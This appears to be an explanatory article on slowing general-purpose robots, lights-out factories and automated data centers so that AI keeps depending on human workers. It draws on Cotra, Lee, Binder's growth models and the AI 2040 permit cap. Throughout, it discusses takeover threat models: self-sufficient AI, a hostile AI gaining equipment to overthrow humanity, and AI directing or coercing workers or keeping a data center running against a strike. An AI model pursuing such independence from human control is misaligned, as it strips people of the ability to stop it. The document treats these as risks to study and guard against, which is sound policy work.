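# Slowing robots, automated factories and data-center construction as an AI safety policy

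## What AI systems still need human workers for

Slowing physical automation is a proposed AI safety policy under which governments would limit machines that can take over manual work in industry. Its targets include general-purpose robots, which can do many different physical tasks without being rebuilt; lights-out factories, which run with no workers on the floor; self-maintaining data centers, where machines diagnose and replace faulty hardware; and automated fabs, the factories that make computer chips. AI software runs on equipment that people build, power and repair. Supporters want AI to keep depending on these workers, so that people could still refuse to work, or stop the machines, if AI systems or the people who control them became dangerous.

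Human leverage is the power people have over a system that stops working or growing when they withhold their labor. In an early statement of the idea, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) of the University of Tokyo wrote that humanity may "deliberately delay the self-sustainability of AI systems to retain this leverage". He added that doing so could entrench a conflict with AI systems built to survive.

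A pace limit, such as a quota on new robots, slows the growth of automated capacity. A staffing rule keeps human labor indispensable by requiring people to be present or in charge, however capable the machine is. How much either policy could achieve depends on what people still do for AI systems, which differs a good deal between data centers and mines.

### Self-sufficient AI

Humans would lose their leverage over AI systems if those systems became what Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, calls self-sufficient. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, along with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain it, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. The AIs would need robots to maintain the power supply and buildings just to survive. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz,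 turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power stations.

The definition depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI system that could run a power plant does not count while people still run the plants. A law could lengthen the time between ability and deployment. Cotra expects that time to be short, because she thinks AI companies, fabs and their suppliers will race to automate as soon as they can, and she doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Part of her reason is that the industry is lightly regulated, which the policy would change.

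Cotra also proposes weaker milestones in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. These milestones depend on how many people a given population of AIs needs, and whether they must be experts or could be anyone willing to follow an AI's instructions. She guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could keep the machines running against everyone else's wishes, so people could lose their leverage over AI long before the number reached zero. She also thinks AI systems might take over and keep control while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

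### Work in and around the data center

Software already does much of the diagnosis in server repair. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes a system that identifies which part of a faulty machine to replace, from more than 100 replaceable parts, and prescribes the repair for a technician to carry out. The manual step can be very simple. Technicians often fix a network card by pulling it out and pushing it back in, which is called reseating. In *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026), an account of one large operator's own network card, reseating fixed the fault 63 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for a supplier's card in the same machines.

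Several companies are trying to give this work to robots. Infobae's *Meta estaría probando robots para reparar servidores y conectar cables* (2026), which relays reporting by Wired, describes trials by Meta, mainly at its site in Altoona, Iowa. One robot plugs and unplugs network cables, and another presses the power buttons of small computers when a person elsewhere tells it to. At a second campus, wheeled robots with six-axis arms are meant to place components more autonomously, which is the closest of these tasks to real repair. The headline of TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* says up to 80 percent of human workload is at stake, but this is one employee's estimate, and according to Infobae it applies only to some workers. Microsoft has tested a two-armed system that does one step of a longer job, with one arm moving cables out of the way while the other inserts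 a transceiver. The robot dogs that Fortune (2026) found patrolling data centers do security work rather than repairs.

Few people work in AI data centers. Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis that puts the usual staff at 15 to 300. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should create 7,500 jobs during construction and 1,000 permanent ones. Data centers are therefore already far along toward Cotra's weaker milestones, since a few hundred cooperative people could keep a very large number of AIs running as long as parts and electricity kept coming.

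Construction needs far more workers. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told Channel 4 News that building factories and data centers will take hundreds of thousands of workers, including electricians, plumbers and carpenters, though he has an obvious interest in the boom. Automation here covers single tasks and leaves the rest to people. RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026) reports that a drilling robot worked in ten phases of data-center construction at ten times human speed.

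Power equipment is at a similar stage. Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that a humanoid checked high-voltage cabinets for faults at a Beijing robot fair in August 2026, and that its maker claimed working deployments in several Chinese provinces. The article does not describe robots that repair the faults they find.

### How long an unattended data center would run

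Suppose the technicians left a data center and nobody replaced them. If every chip fails independently at the same constant yearly rate f, the share of chips still working after t years is e^(−ft).

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained an earlier AI model, provides a starting point for f. It reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 30.1 percent of the interruptions to faulty GPUs and 17.2 percent to their memory. Together, these make about 198 faults in 54 days, or roughly 1,340 a year, equal to 8 percent of the number of GPUs.

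Newer data from Meta suggest a lower failure rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 30.3 percent of them due to GPU memory or GPU computing faults. With eight GPUs to a server, f is about 3 percent a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports a much higher rate at IBM, where 2 to 5 percent of hardware in AI clusters failed each month, or 24 to 60 percent a year.

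| Yearly failure rate f | Basis | Working after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Salpekar and colleagues, GPU faults | 97% | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
| 8% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, GPU faults | 92% | 67% | 45% | 9 years |
| 24% | IBM's lower figure, all hardware | 79% | 30% | 9% | 3 years |
| 60% | IBM's upper figure, all hardware | 55% | 5% | 0.2% | 14 months |

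The two GPU rates count interruptions, so they overstate how often chips fail permanently. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training software fixed 73 percent of failures. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports a year's log of 128 older GPUs, in which only 8 of 58 incidents required a new part, and only one of those parts was a GPU. But the other seven were processors and network cards, and a healthy GPU is of little use in a server that has lost one of those, so counting only GPU faults misses most of the ways a machine can drop out. The formula also ignores aging hardware, which would raise f over time.

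Spare capacity would further delay the effect of a repair strike. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates that large systems need 5 to 20 percent more machines than the work requires, to absorb GPU failures. At f = 8 percent, a site with 20 percent to spare would run for more than two years before it fell short. Large training jobs are more fragile, since in the usual design one failed GPU stops all the others. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. Their software takes only the affected group of machines offline, which raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 percent. Engineering of this kind makes a repair strike even less effective.

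All of this assumes that chips fail one by one. But power, cooling and networking systems serve thousands of chips together, so one fault can take out a row or a whole building. Network equipment rarely breaks. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, the Chinese company Alibaba found that 0.051 percent of the switches that connect its server racks had critical errors or crashes in a month. Alibaba still gives each rack two switches, because if a rack had only one, its failure would cut off every server in the rack. Cooling caused just 2 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues tabulated, but people were maintaining the cooling systems in those buildings. Without cooling, chips overheat and shut down. A data center that loses grid power can run on its batteries and generators until the fuel runs out.

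If technicians stopped repairing its servers, a data center would take between one year and two decades to lose half its capacity, but if its electricity were cut off, it would stop as soon as its backup power ran out. The people who run the power supply therefore matter most to a law meant to ensure that humans can stop AI systems quickly. An owner with a warehouse of spare parts and a few loyal staff could also outlast a refusal by server technicians to make repairs.

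### Chips, mines and transport

An AI population that cannot get new chips can persist for years, but it cannot grow for long. There is little evidence on how much chip making still depends on people. In modern fabs, overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines, and Lee supposes that most other routine tasks are automated too. People are still needed to repair broken machines, which takes very specific knowledge and sometimes has to be done in the middle of the night. Lee says he does not know the industry well. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chip supply chain, starting with how automated the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving also wants to fund work on which parts of the chain could stay dependent on people after the technology to replace them exists.

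Further up the chain, the work is spread across many places. Lee's examples are mining, logging, replacing fiber-optic cable on telephone poles and pulling it through crawl spaces. A robot might do 99 percent of such a job, but a person has to be there to do the rest, even if the site is a mine in Chile. Likewise, if a self-driving truck needs a person to unload it, that person has to be where the truck is. Lee thinks the number of people AI systems need will fall slowly, in large part because the work is so dispersed.

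### What humanoid robots do now

General-purpose robots are meant for scattered odd jobs, and humanoids are the best-known kind. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, compared with some 542,000 ordinary industrial robots installed in 2024. Many of the humanoids did no productive work, and carmakers were testing them in numbers ranging from single digits to tens per plant. The market research firm IDC (2026) put total humanoid shipments in 2025 above 18,000, with more than 85 percent going to performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

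The counts for 2026 are higher, but they differ widely. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports just over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, with more than 60 percent for entertainment, research and data collection, 13 percent for manufacturing and 5 percent for warehouses and logistics. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports 19,100, with over 70 percent for "industrial and commercial" uses, a category that could include greeting customers in shops. Global Times reports more than 40,000 from China alone. Counterpoint's figures imply that around 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in those six months.

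Some of those robots may be doing work that justifies their cost. In the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), the Chinese maker AgiBot says its robots now do real production work. It says the first workstation took four months to set up and each later one took one to two weeks, though these are claims about its own product. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of the year, with most of the growth in theme parks, shops and reception desks, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). It still classed factory and warehouse use as proof of concept.

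### How soon people could become unnecessary

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years and more likely than not will arrive within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never arriving, with a median estimate of 50 years.

Lee and Cotra differ first about what holds robots back. Lee points to the human hand, with its dense touch sensors and fine control of force, and says no robot on sale comes near it. Cotra suspects the larger problem is the software that controls the robot. If so, better AI could make existing bodies useful quite suddenly. Some evidence favors her view, though it does not settle whether robot hands are good enough. Coefficient Giving cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for robotic manipulation are trained with about 1 percent of the computing power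 used for leading models in other fields, and that the scarce input appears to be data. Many of today's humanoid robots are collecting that data rather than doing factory work.

Lee considers durability even more important. A prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair within days, while a human body works for decades. Meanwhile, cheaper specialized machines can do 90 percent of most tasks with a person working alongside them, so he expects people and robots to keep complementing each other. As a caution, he cites Starship, whose sidewalk delivery robots worked well six years ago but are still not everywhere.

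Human workers also have tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every semiconductor worker vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on such knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that sufficiently capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks it's possible that very advanced AI could do without humanoid robots by designing tiny self-replicating machines partly based on biology. Lee thinks that could also take decades.

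Lee and Cotra disagree less about the weaker milestones. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society of people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could do everything themselves. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough, alongside millions of robots.

Lee and Cotra disagree less than one might expect about how quickly manufacturing could scale. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Counterpoint expects just over 50,000 humanoids to ship in 2026, and if that number doubled every year, the running total would pass 100 million in 2036, at the end of Cotra's ten years. Lee grants that such growth is predictable once it begins, and he said a rapid rise in the number of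 humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have nearly quadrupled in a year, but he and Cotra have not yet agreed on whether machines that mostly dance, greet visitors and gather data count as the start of that growth.

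## The argument for holding back robots and automated industry

Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could do without people. The case for delaying that point by law rests on four premises, which could hold on either timetable:

1. AI systems that depend on human labor cannot get rid of people without destroying what keeps them running.
2. General-purpose robots and automated industry would end this dependence.
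3. Laws can delay that.
4. The time or power people gain is worth the wealth they give up.

Most statements of the argument are short and informal. Christopher Butler's *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross* (2025) calls for a treaty that would deny AI systems robot bodies and keep them from operating vehicles, aircraft, power grids and weapons. Butler fears that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could multiply beyond control once it could move about the world. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, proposed banning robots dexterous enough to repair power lines or replace failed servers, so that computers would still need people to maintain them.

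The premise that AI systems depend on people is more convincing as a claim about extinction than as one about loss of control. In her debate with Lee, Cotra said that AI systems would seem to need self-sufficiency before they could kill everyone, but she doesn't think they would need it to take control.

Leverage can also shrink gradually. One way to measure it is by how much an industry's output would fall if everyone in it stopped working. In farming, output would still fall by 100 percent, since tractors and harvesters do nothing on their own. Cotra, writing in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, uses the word adequacy for the point at which the loss first drops below 100 percent because the machines could barely keep production going without people. At parity, removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if people left, as in chess,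 where a human partner now makes a computer play worse. Strikers can stop production only until adequacy. After that they can slow it, but by less and less, until a strike no longer reduces output. Cotra expects AI research to cross all three thresholds before the industries that make chips and electricity do.

### Leverage over AI and leverage over governments

A technician who could help shut down a dangerous AI has leverage over it, which is different from the leverage taxpayers and soldiers have over their government. People could lose one kind while keeping the other.

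In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, worries mainly about governments. He argues that states have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes and fight. Rulers funded by oil can often ignore their people, and he thinks full automation could put every state in that position. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, the computer scientist David Duvenaud gave a similar account of the West over the last two or three centuries. He said that states needed their people, that life can only get so bad for people who are needed, and that freedom and private property were the most effective recipe for growth.

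Being needed gives people power only if they can also refuse. Slaveholders, for example, needed the people they enslaved. Duvenaud's own explanation assumes that free people are more productive than unfree ones, which might stop being true if an AI could watch and direct a coerced worker's every movement.

Citizens could lose their leverage even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Obedient AI might make matters worse, since a ruler with automated factories and weapons would need fewer willing officials and soldiers. *Alignment*, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, would not solve this problem. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* likewise argues that even if the technical side fully succeeds, nobody knows what to do next.

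The two kinds of leverage therefore need different laws. A few hundred licensed technicians might be enough to stop the AIs in a data center, but their jobs would give other citizens no leverage over the government. For citizens to keep that leverage, enough of them would need paid work to matter to the treasury and the army. A staffing rule would also protect nobody outside the data center if the technicians sided with its owner.

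### The three stages of an industrial explosion

Supporters of holding robots back worry about speed as well as dependence. Once robots can build robots and factories, production could compound in what is called an industrial explosion. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide this process into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers through cameras and microphones and reorganizes the firms they work for. Davidson and Hadshar guess that workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would double as people who lost office jobs to AI took up manual work. Together, these changes would increase physical output roughly tenfold without any new robots.

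The second stage is robot factories, where machines would make parts for other machines until the network as a whole could reproduce itself, though no single robot would copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building. Small things can be built faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest time in which the number of robots could double.

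The robot stage matters most to the policy because it ends the need for human labor. Davidson and Hadshar estimate its starting speed in two ways. The first starts from US manufacturing, which produces value each year equal to about half its physical capital. Factories that made only more factories would therefore double in about two years, or in about one if AI managed them much better. The second is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. If a manual worker earns $40,000 a year and a robot does the work of six, a $100,000 robot earns back its price in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also puts the payback time at under six months. But fast growth would require new factories as well as new robots, and Davidson and Hadshar's second method also gives a doubling time of about a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

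Forethought argues that a faster industrial explosion would let a hostile AI gain the equipment to overthrow humanity sooner, could give the leading country a decisive military advantage, and would produce more energy and chips for AI.

### Binder's growth model

Binder estimates a similar speed using better data. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which show what every industry buys from every other. An entry for aluminum smelting, for example, might list the electricity, ore and machining used to make the metal. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The latest detailed set is from 2017 and covers 402 industries.

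His method, which he sets out in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, treats the economy as a machine for copying itself. Let x be a list of how much each industry produces in a year. If nobody consumes anything, all of it goes to three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here Ax is the material that industries use up, Dx is the equipment needed to replace what wears out, and gKx is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate g. John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest g that any mix of industries can sustain. The doubling time is then ln 2 / g.

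The equation has no term for human workers, because Binder assumes that factories can make their replacements. He adds robots at $30,000 each and data centers to run the AI that controls them. After he allows for construction delays and poorer ores, g comes to 0.59 a year with plants at emergency levels of use, and 0.95 if they run every hour of the week. The economy would double in 14 months in the first case and 9 in the second. If people consumed half of the output instead of reinvesting it all, the economy would double every 20 months, according to Binder's essay.

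Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If labor could be manufactured, investing much more would make sense.

Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but his technical results suggest a larger effect. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times the computing power, the doubling time at current levels of plant use rises from about 15 months to just over two years. Growth would still be very fast, but the difference matters for a policy that works by making robots expensive.

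Growth would also start more slowly than the headline estimate. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, which models the transition from today's economy, electricity output takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. The US makes too few machine tools and too little metal to begin at full speed.

Rivals would fear falling behind because of this growth. If two countries are both growing at full speed, doubling their output every year, and one started two years earlier, the leader produces four times as much. In the first few years, a two-year lead would give a much smaller advantage, based on Binder's figures for the transition.

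All of these numbers depend on Binder's assumption of full automation. He says that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation will not happen.

### What each kind of rule would preserve

Binder points out that if machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers freed from those tasks could all move to the remaining one. Output could then grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers held it back. He expects that someone would have automated the last task by then.

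His arithmetic works equally well if a law, rather than a technical limit, reserves the task for people. If people must do a share h of all tasks, output can grow by a factor of 1/h:

| Share of tasks reserved for people | Growth before labor runs short | Time to get there at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1 year |
| 20% | 5 times | 2.3 years |
| 5% | 20 times | 4.3 years |
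| 1% | 100 times | 6.6 years |

A staffing rule could therefore keep a human veto over production while hardly slowing it for several years. The rule would still cost firms something, because they would have to keep some of the things they buy only because they employ people. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* lists offices, drivers' cabs and payroll systems among these. The table also assumes that workers can move freely wherever the law requires them. Lee's remote mines suggest that many could not, so shortages would probably appear earlier.

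The same rule would eventually limit growth very strictly. Once everyone who could do the reserved work was doing it, output could grow only as fast as the workforce or its productivity. Governments would then face pressure to let each person oversee more machines. Each time they agreed, growth would resume and fewer people would hold the veto.

A pace limit, by contrast, can slow production a great deal and still allow factories with no workers. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, a scenario in which nations cap growth at one doubling a year. Only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and a citizens' dividend shares out the proceeds. The cap gives people more time, but most of them could not threaten to stop working because they have no jobs.

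Binder's second paper also suggests where a pace limit would have to apply. He considers an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, while outside investors add a share s of GDP each year. If each dollar of yearly output requires k dollars of capital, the sector matches the rest of the economy after

T = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s)

years. Because s sits inside a logarithm, it has little effect. With investment at 13 percent of GDP, T is about five years, and at 0.1 percent it is about twelve. A law that kept out more than 99 percent of the outside money would gain only seven years. To do better, it would have to restrict how fast automated factories could expand with their own output, which means lowering g.

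A staffing rule is also weak against anyone willing to break it. If a data center could run without technicians and only the law required them to be there, an AI or an owner who ignored the law could keep it running after they walked out. The rule would restrain a company that feared fines, but it would restrain a hostile AI only if the building physically could not operate without people or there were too few robots to replace them. Limiting the number of capable robots can therefore provide leverage over AI that a staffing rule alone cannot, though only while that number stays low.

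### Whether a very capable AI would need robots

*Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?*, an online post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), raises perhaps the most basic doubt, which is that robots might add only a negligible amount to the danger if an ASI had many other ways to take power. Widespread robots would still give it bodies to use and help it secure its data centers. Its author had found almost nothing written on the question.

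There is still not much of an answer. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson believe that combining leading AI models with general-purpose robots creates risks well beyond physical accidents, but they have not measured those risks. Lee's replies to readers of Understanding AI are more specific. He argues that building a top military takes natural resources, infrastructure and years of work, as well as money and know-how. People would have to issue permits for the factories and staff them, and they would notice what was being built. With large numbers of robots, fewer people would be there to notice.

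Lee's reply is most convincing for an AI that is only somewhat more capable than people, and less so for one that could invent new ways of making things, as Cotra thinks a very advanced AI might. So the policy probably reduces risk most during a middle period of unknown length, when AI systems are capable enough to be dangerous but still need ordinary industry.

### AI that directs people

AI systems might not need robots if people would do the work for them. Some people already follow instructions from software, such as warehouse staff who pack the items a computer selects and drivers who take the route on their phones. The tenfold growth in Forethought's first stage comes from people working under this kind of direction. Someone paid to follow such instructions may not know what the work is for, and if they refuse, another person who needs the money can replace them.

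This is a serious problem for the premise that dependence makes people safe, which holds only if workers can find out what they are contributing to and refuse together. Worker movements are one way to meet that condition, and Sterri and Skjelbred suggest in *Automation and Its Discontents* that the most effective path to human survival may run through them. Restrictions on robots would also help by keeping the number of workers high, since tens of millions of people are harder to deceive or coerce than a few hundred. Somebody would still have to organize the refusal.

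### Software that gets ahead of the robots

Holding back robots while AI software improves could lead to a more sudden change later. When the limits ended, or a government gave in to pressure to lift them, far better AI would be available to run whatever machines people could build. That pressure would grow over time, since each improvement in software would make robots more valuable.

Binder's work on the transition suggests a limit to how sudden this would be. He assumes AI that can already do everything and an economy with almost no robots, which is close to the situation after a long ban. Electricity still takes about four years to double, because new power stations and machinery take time to build. He adds that an economy that had already shifted toward automation and heavy industry would get through the transition faster. A ban that covered only robots would still allow that shift,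 since firms could go on building power plants and machine tools that robots could later use.

In one respect, a limit on robots would make a sudden change less likely. If better software made existing humanoids useful all at once, as Cotra's view implies, ten million mediocre robots would be a much bigger risk than ten thousand. The objection is strongest against a complete ban with a fixed end date. A quota that rose every year would let the number of robots grow gradually, so people could find out what goes wrong while there were still few of them.

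### Limits on chips

Governments might get much of the benefit by limiting AI chips, which many people already propose for other reasons. Robot developers need chips to train their models and to run the simulations that produce some of their training data. A shortage would therefore slow robotics without a separate law.

Slowing data-center construction might not slow robotics by much, because Epoch AI's finding suggests that robot developers lack data more than chips. Running the robots would also take little hardware, on Binder's central assumptions. He assumes that matching a human brain takes one petaFLOP per second, or a million billion calculations per second, and that a server with eight GPUs delivers about thirty times that. One server could then control 30 robots, and 2.7 million GPUs could control ten million. The brain estimate he borrows has a range that spans a factor of 10,000,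 so the true number of GPUs could be very different.

A commenter on Binder's first paper thinks advanced chips could plausibly be the main bottleneck in an industrial explosion, because doubling their production every year could be difficult with current technology. The commenter thinks this is unlikely to prevent a fairly fast explosion, however. Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck, because they make up a small part of the capital his model requires, but he says he has not studied the question in detail. If chips were the bottleneck, limits on them would also restrain robots, but they would not keep people necessary, because a country with few chips could use them to run automated factories.

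### Enforcement and cost

One reply to the proposed ban on dexterous robots suggested a milder law under which repair robots would take orders only from an on-site operator, never over the internet, and each operator could run up to ten robots. This would cost far less than a ban, but it may be harder to enforce. The reader who wanted the ban answered that nobody can easily tell whether a robot has a wireless connection, whereas human-level dexterity is easier to spot.

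RAND, a US research organization, finds few if any ways to broadly limit combinations of robot abilities without endangering economic competitiveness. It still recommends banning the most dangerous combinations, and favors specialized designs and required levels of security. Binder expects regulation to slow automation but thinks stopping it would be very hard, partly because he believes some country would always allow it. Slowing automation would be enough for the argument to hold, provided people use the extra time.

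Binder thinks full automation could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American within a decade or so. If he is right, each year of delay would keep billions of people poorer for another year. If Lee is right that capable robots are decades away, a limit would do much less harm in the near term, but it would also prevent less.

Another reader of Understanding AI argued that effort would be better spent on alignment, which would let people have the robots and the wealth safely, but admitted that alignment is not certain to work. Slowing robots could give researchers more time to work on alignment, but a few extra years would do little for citizens if their governments no longer needed them afterward.

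## A tradable cap on robots and AI chips: the AI 2040 Plan A proposal

The most detailed pace limit on robots so far is part of a larger plan to slow AI. That plan is *AI 2040* (2026), a year-by-year scenario better known as Plan A. Its publisher, the nonprofit AI Futures Project, also produced AI 2027, a widely read forecast of how AI could end in catastrophe. In the *AI 2040* scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the US and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready.

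### From a chip agreement to a robot cap

In the scenario, the US president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the first steps. Owners of data centers and chip factories publish their large purchases and sales, each country sends inspectors to the other's sites, and all training of new models stops. Most other countries join, forming a group called the Consortium. Research resumes in 2030 under rules that make nearly all of it public. AI systems then improve until they match top human experts in 2035, when the Consortium pauses again.

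AI of that quality would transform industry well before 2035. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, gives two reasons for controlling this growth too. If the US grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the US would be nine times larger relative to China after ten years and could easily crush it. Someone could also turn medical advances into biological weapons. The Consortium therefore confines industry that uses AI to special economic zones, which all parties monitor much as they monitor data centers.

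Its members also agree that robot and chip production may grow no more than fourfold a year. Firms must buy tradable permits, much as in the cap-and-trade systems that some governments use for pollution. In 2032 the US cap is 80 million robots and AI chips with the computing power of 5 billion Nvidia H100s. A robot permit costs on the order of $200,000. The scenario's economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032 and a little over 80 percent a year from 2033, which is slower than the growth in the number of robots.

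Under Plan A, the US government pays out most of the permit fees as a citizen's dividend. Hamamoto reports that each American adult gets $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. People in other countries get an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years, which the authors call a concession to political reality. When the plan came out in July, Alexander put the American dividend at $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The authors say they are uncertain about these numbers, and they have kept revising the text.

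### Output or total stock

A cap of 80 million robots could limit how many a country may build in a year or how many it may have. The plan's wording supports both readings because it limits the growth of production but gives the 2032 cap as a number of robots and chips, without saying "per year."

The chip figures suggest that the cap applies to the total stock of chips rather than to each year's output. Hamamoto reports that the US gets 35 percent of the world's quota, so the world cap in 2032 would be about 14 billion H100-equivalents. If that were one year's output, fourfold growth would add another 57 billion in 2033, bringing the world's total to over 70 billion before 2034 began. The scenario's figure for 2034 is 60 billion, which fits much better with a total that grew from 14 billion to 57 billion in a year.

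As long as production grows at the full rate, the two readings differ little. If firms build Y robots this year, they built a quarter as many last year and a sixteenth as many the year before, so the total is

Y (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 4Y/3

Three-quarters of all robots would be less than a year old. The difference between capping the total number of robots and capping yearly output matters when governments want growth to stop. If they froze a cap on the total, firms could only replace robots that wore out, but if they froze a cap on output at 80 million, US firms could keep building 80 million robots every year.

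### Whether $200,000 is too cheap

Suppose a $30,000 robot, the price Binder uses in his growth model, does work that would otherwise cost $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it saves its owner $5,040 a week and pays for itself in about six weeks. Adding a $200,000 permit extends that to about 46 weeks. One reviewer, who endorses much of the plan, expected permits to cost more than $200,000. A firm that could recover its outlay within a year would have good reason to bid higher.

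How much higher depends on how long the permit lasts and what return the firm could earn elsewhere. The robot's work is worth $262,800 a year. If the robot wears out in three years, owning it costs about $13,000 a year when investors expect a 10 percent return, and about $34,000 when they expect 80 percent. The table shows the most a firm could pay for the permit, after covering the cost of the robot, without losing money.

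| Permit lasts | Investors expect 10% a year | Investors expect 80% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $230,000 | $130,000 |
| 3 years | $620,000 | $240,000 |
| Forever | $2.5 million | $290,000 |

The scenario's economy grows by more than 80 percent a year from 2033, so investors would have many other ways to make money quickly and would want a higher annual return than the 10 percent they might accept today. At 10 percent, a permanent permit for $200,000 would be a bargain, but at the higher return that price is much closer to what firms would pay.

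The table's figures also hold only if the work stays worth $30 an hour. Eighty million robots working around the clock would supply as many hours as 336 million people in 40-hour jobs, about twice the current US workforce. Unless demand for manual work rose enormously, its price would fall, and firms would pay less for permits. Robots would also earn less if they had to stop for charging and repair. If they worked half the hours, the 46 weeks would become 91. The reviewer's suspicion is reasonable for an economy like today's, but $200,000 could be about right for the scenario's economy.

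Permit sales at this price would also roughly cover the dividend. Paying $45,000 to some 270 million American adults costs about $12 trillion. If the US total rose from 20 million to 80 million robots in 2032, selling the 60 million new permits at $200,000 each would raise about the same amount, not counting any chip fees.

### Where the robots would go

In an auction, robots go to whoever can earn the most from them. A household robot that saved two hours of work a day, valued at $30 an hour, would take more than ten years to pay back $230,000, so few families would buy one. A data center with a million H100-equivalents has around $10 billion of chips, at the prices Hamamoto quotes. If its owner replaced a staff of 300 with as many robots, the robots and permits would add less than 1 percent to the cost of the chips.

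Under a tradable cap, data-center technicians could therefore be among the first workers firms replace, although they are the workers supporters of human leverage most want to keep. The same is probably true of fab workers, because stopping a production line is very expensive. People would keep more of the part-time and scattered work that robots do less profitably, but that work gives them little power over AI. To preserve human leverage, governments would have to ban robots from certain buildings, however much the owners offered to pay.

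Plan A does not try to keep human labor indispensable. In the current version, 52 percent of Americans have jobs in 2033 and 17 percent in 2038, according to Hamamoto. In 2040, people hand over so many institutions and so much equipment to AIs that they could no longer shut everything down. Plan A allows this on the expectation that researchers will have made AI trustworthy by then.

Until then, permit fees could have the same effect as oil revenue in Binder's argument, since a government that collects trillions of dollars from robot owners has less need to tax ordinary work. Voters could still punish a government that cut the dividend.

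### What a limit of fourfold growth protects

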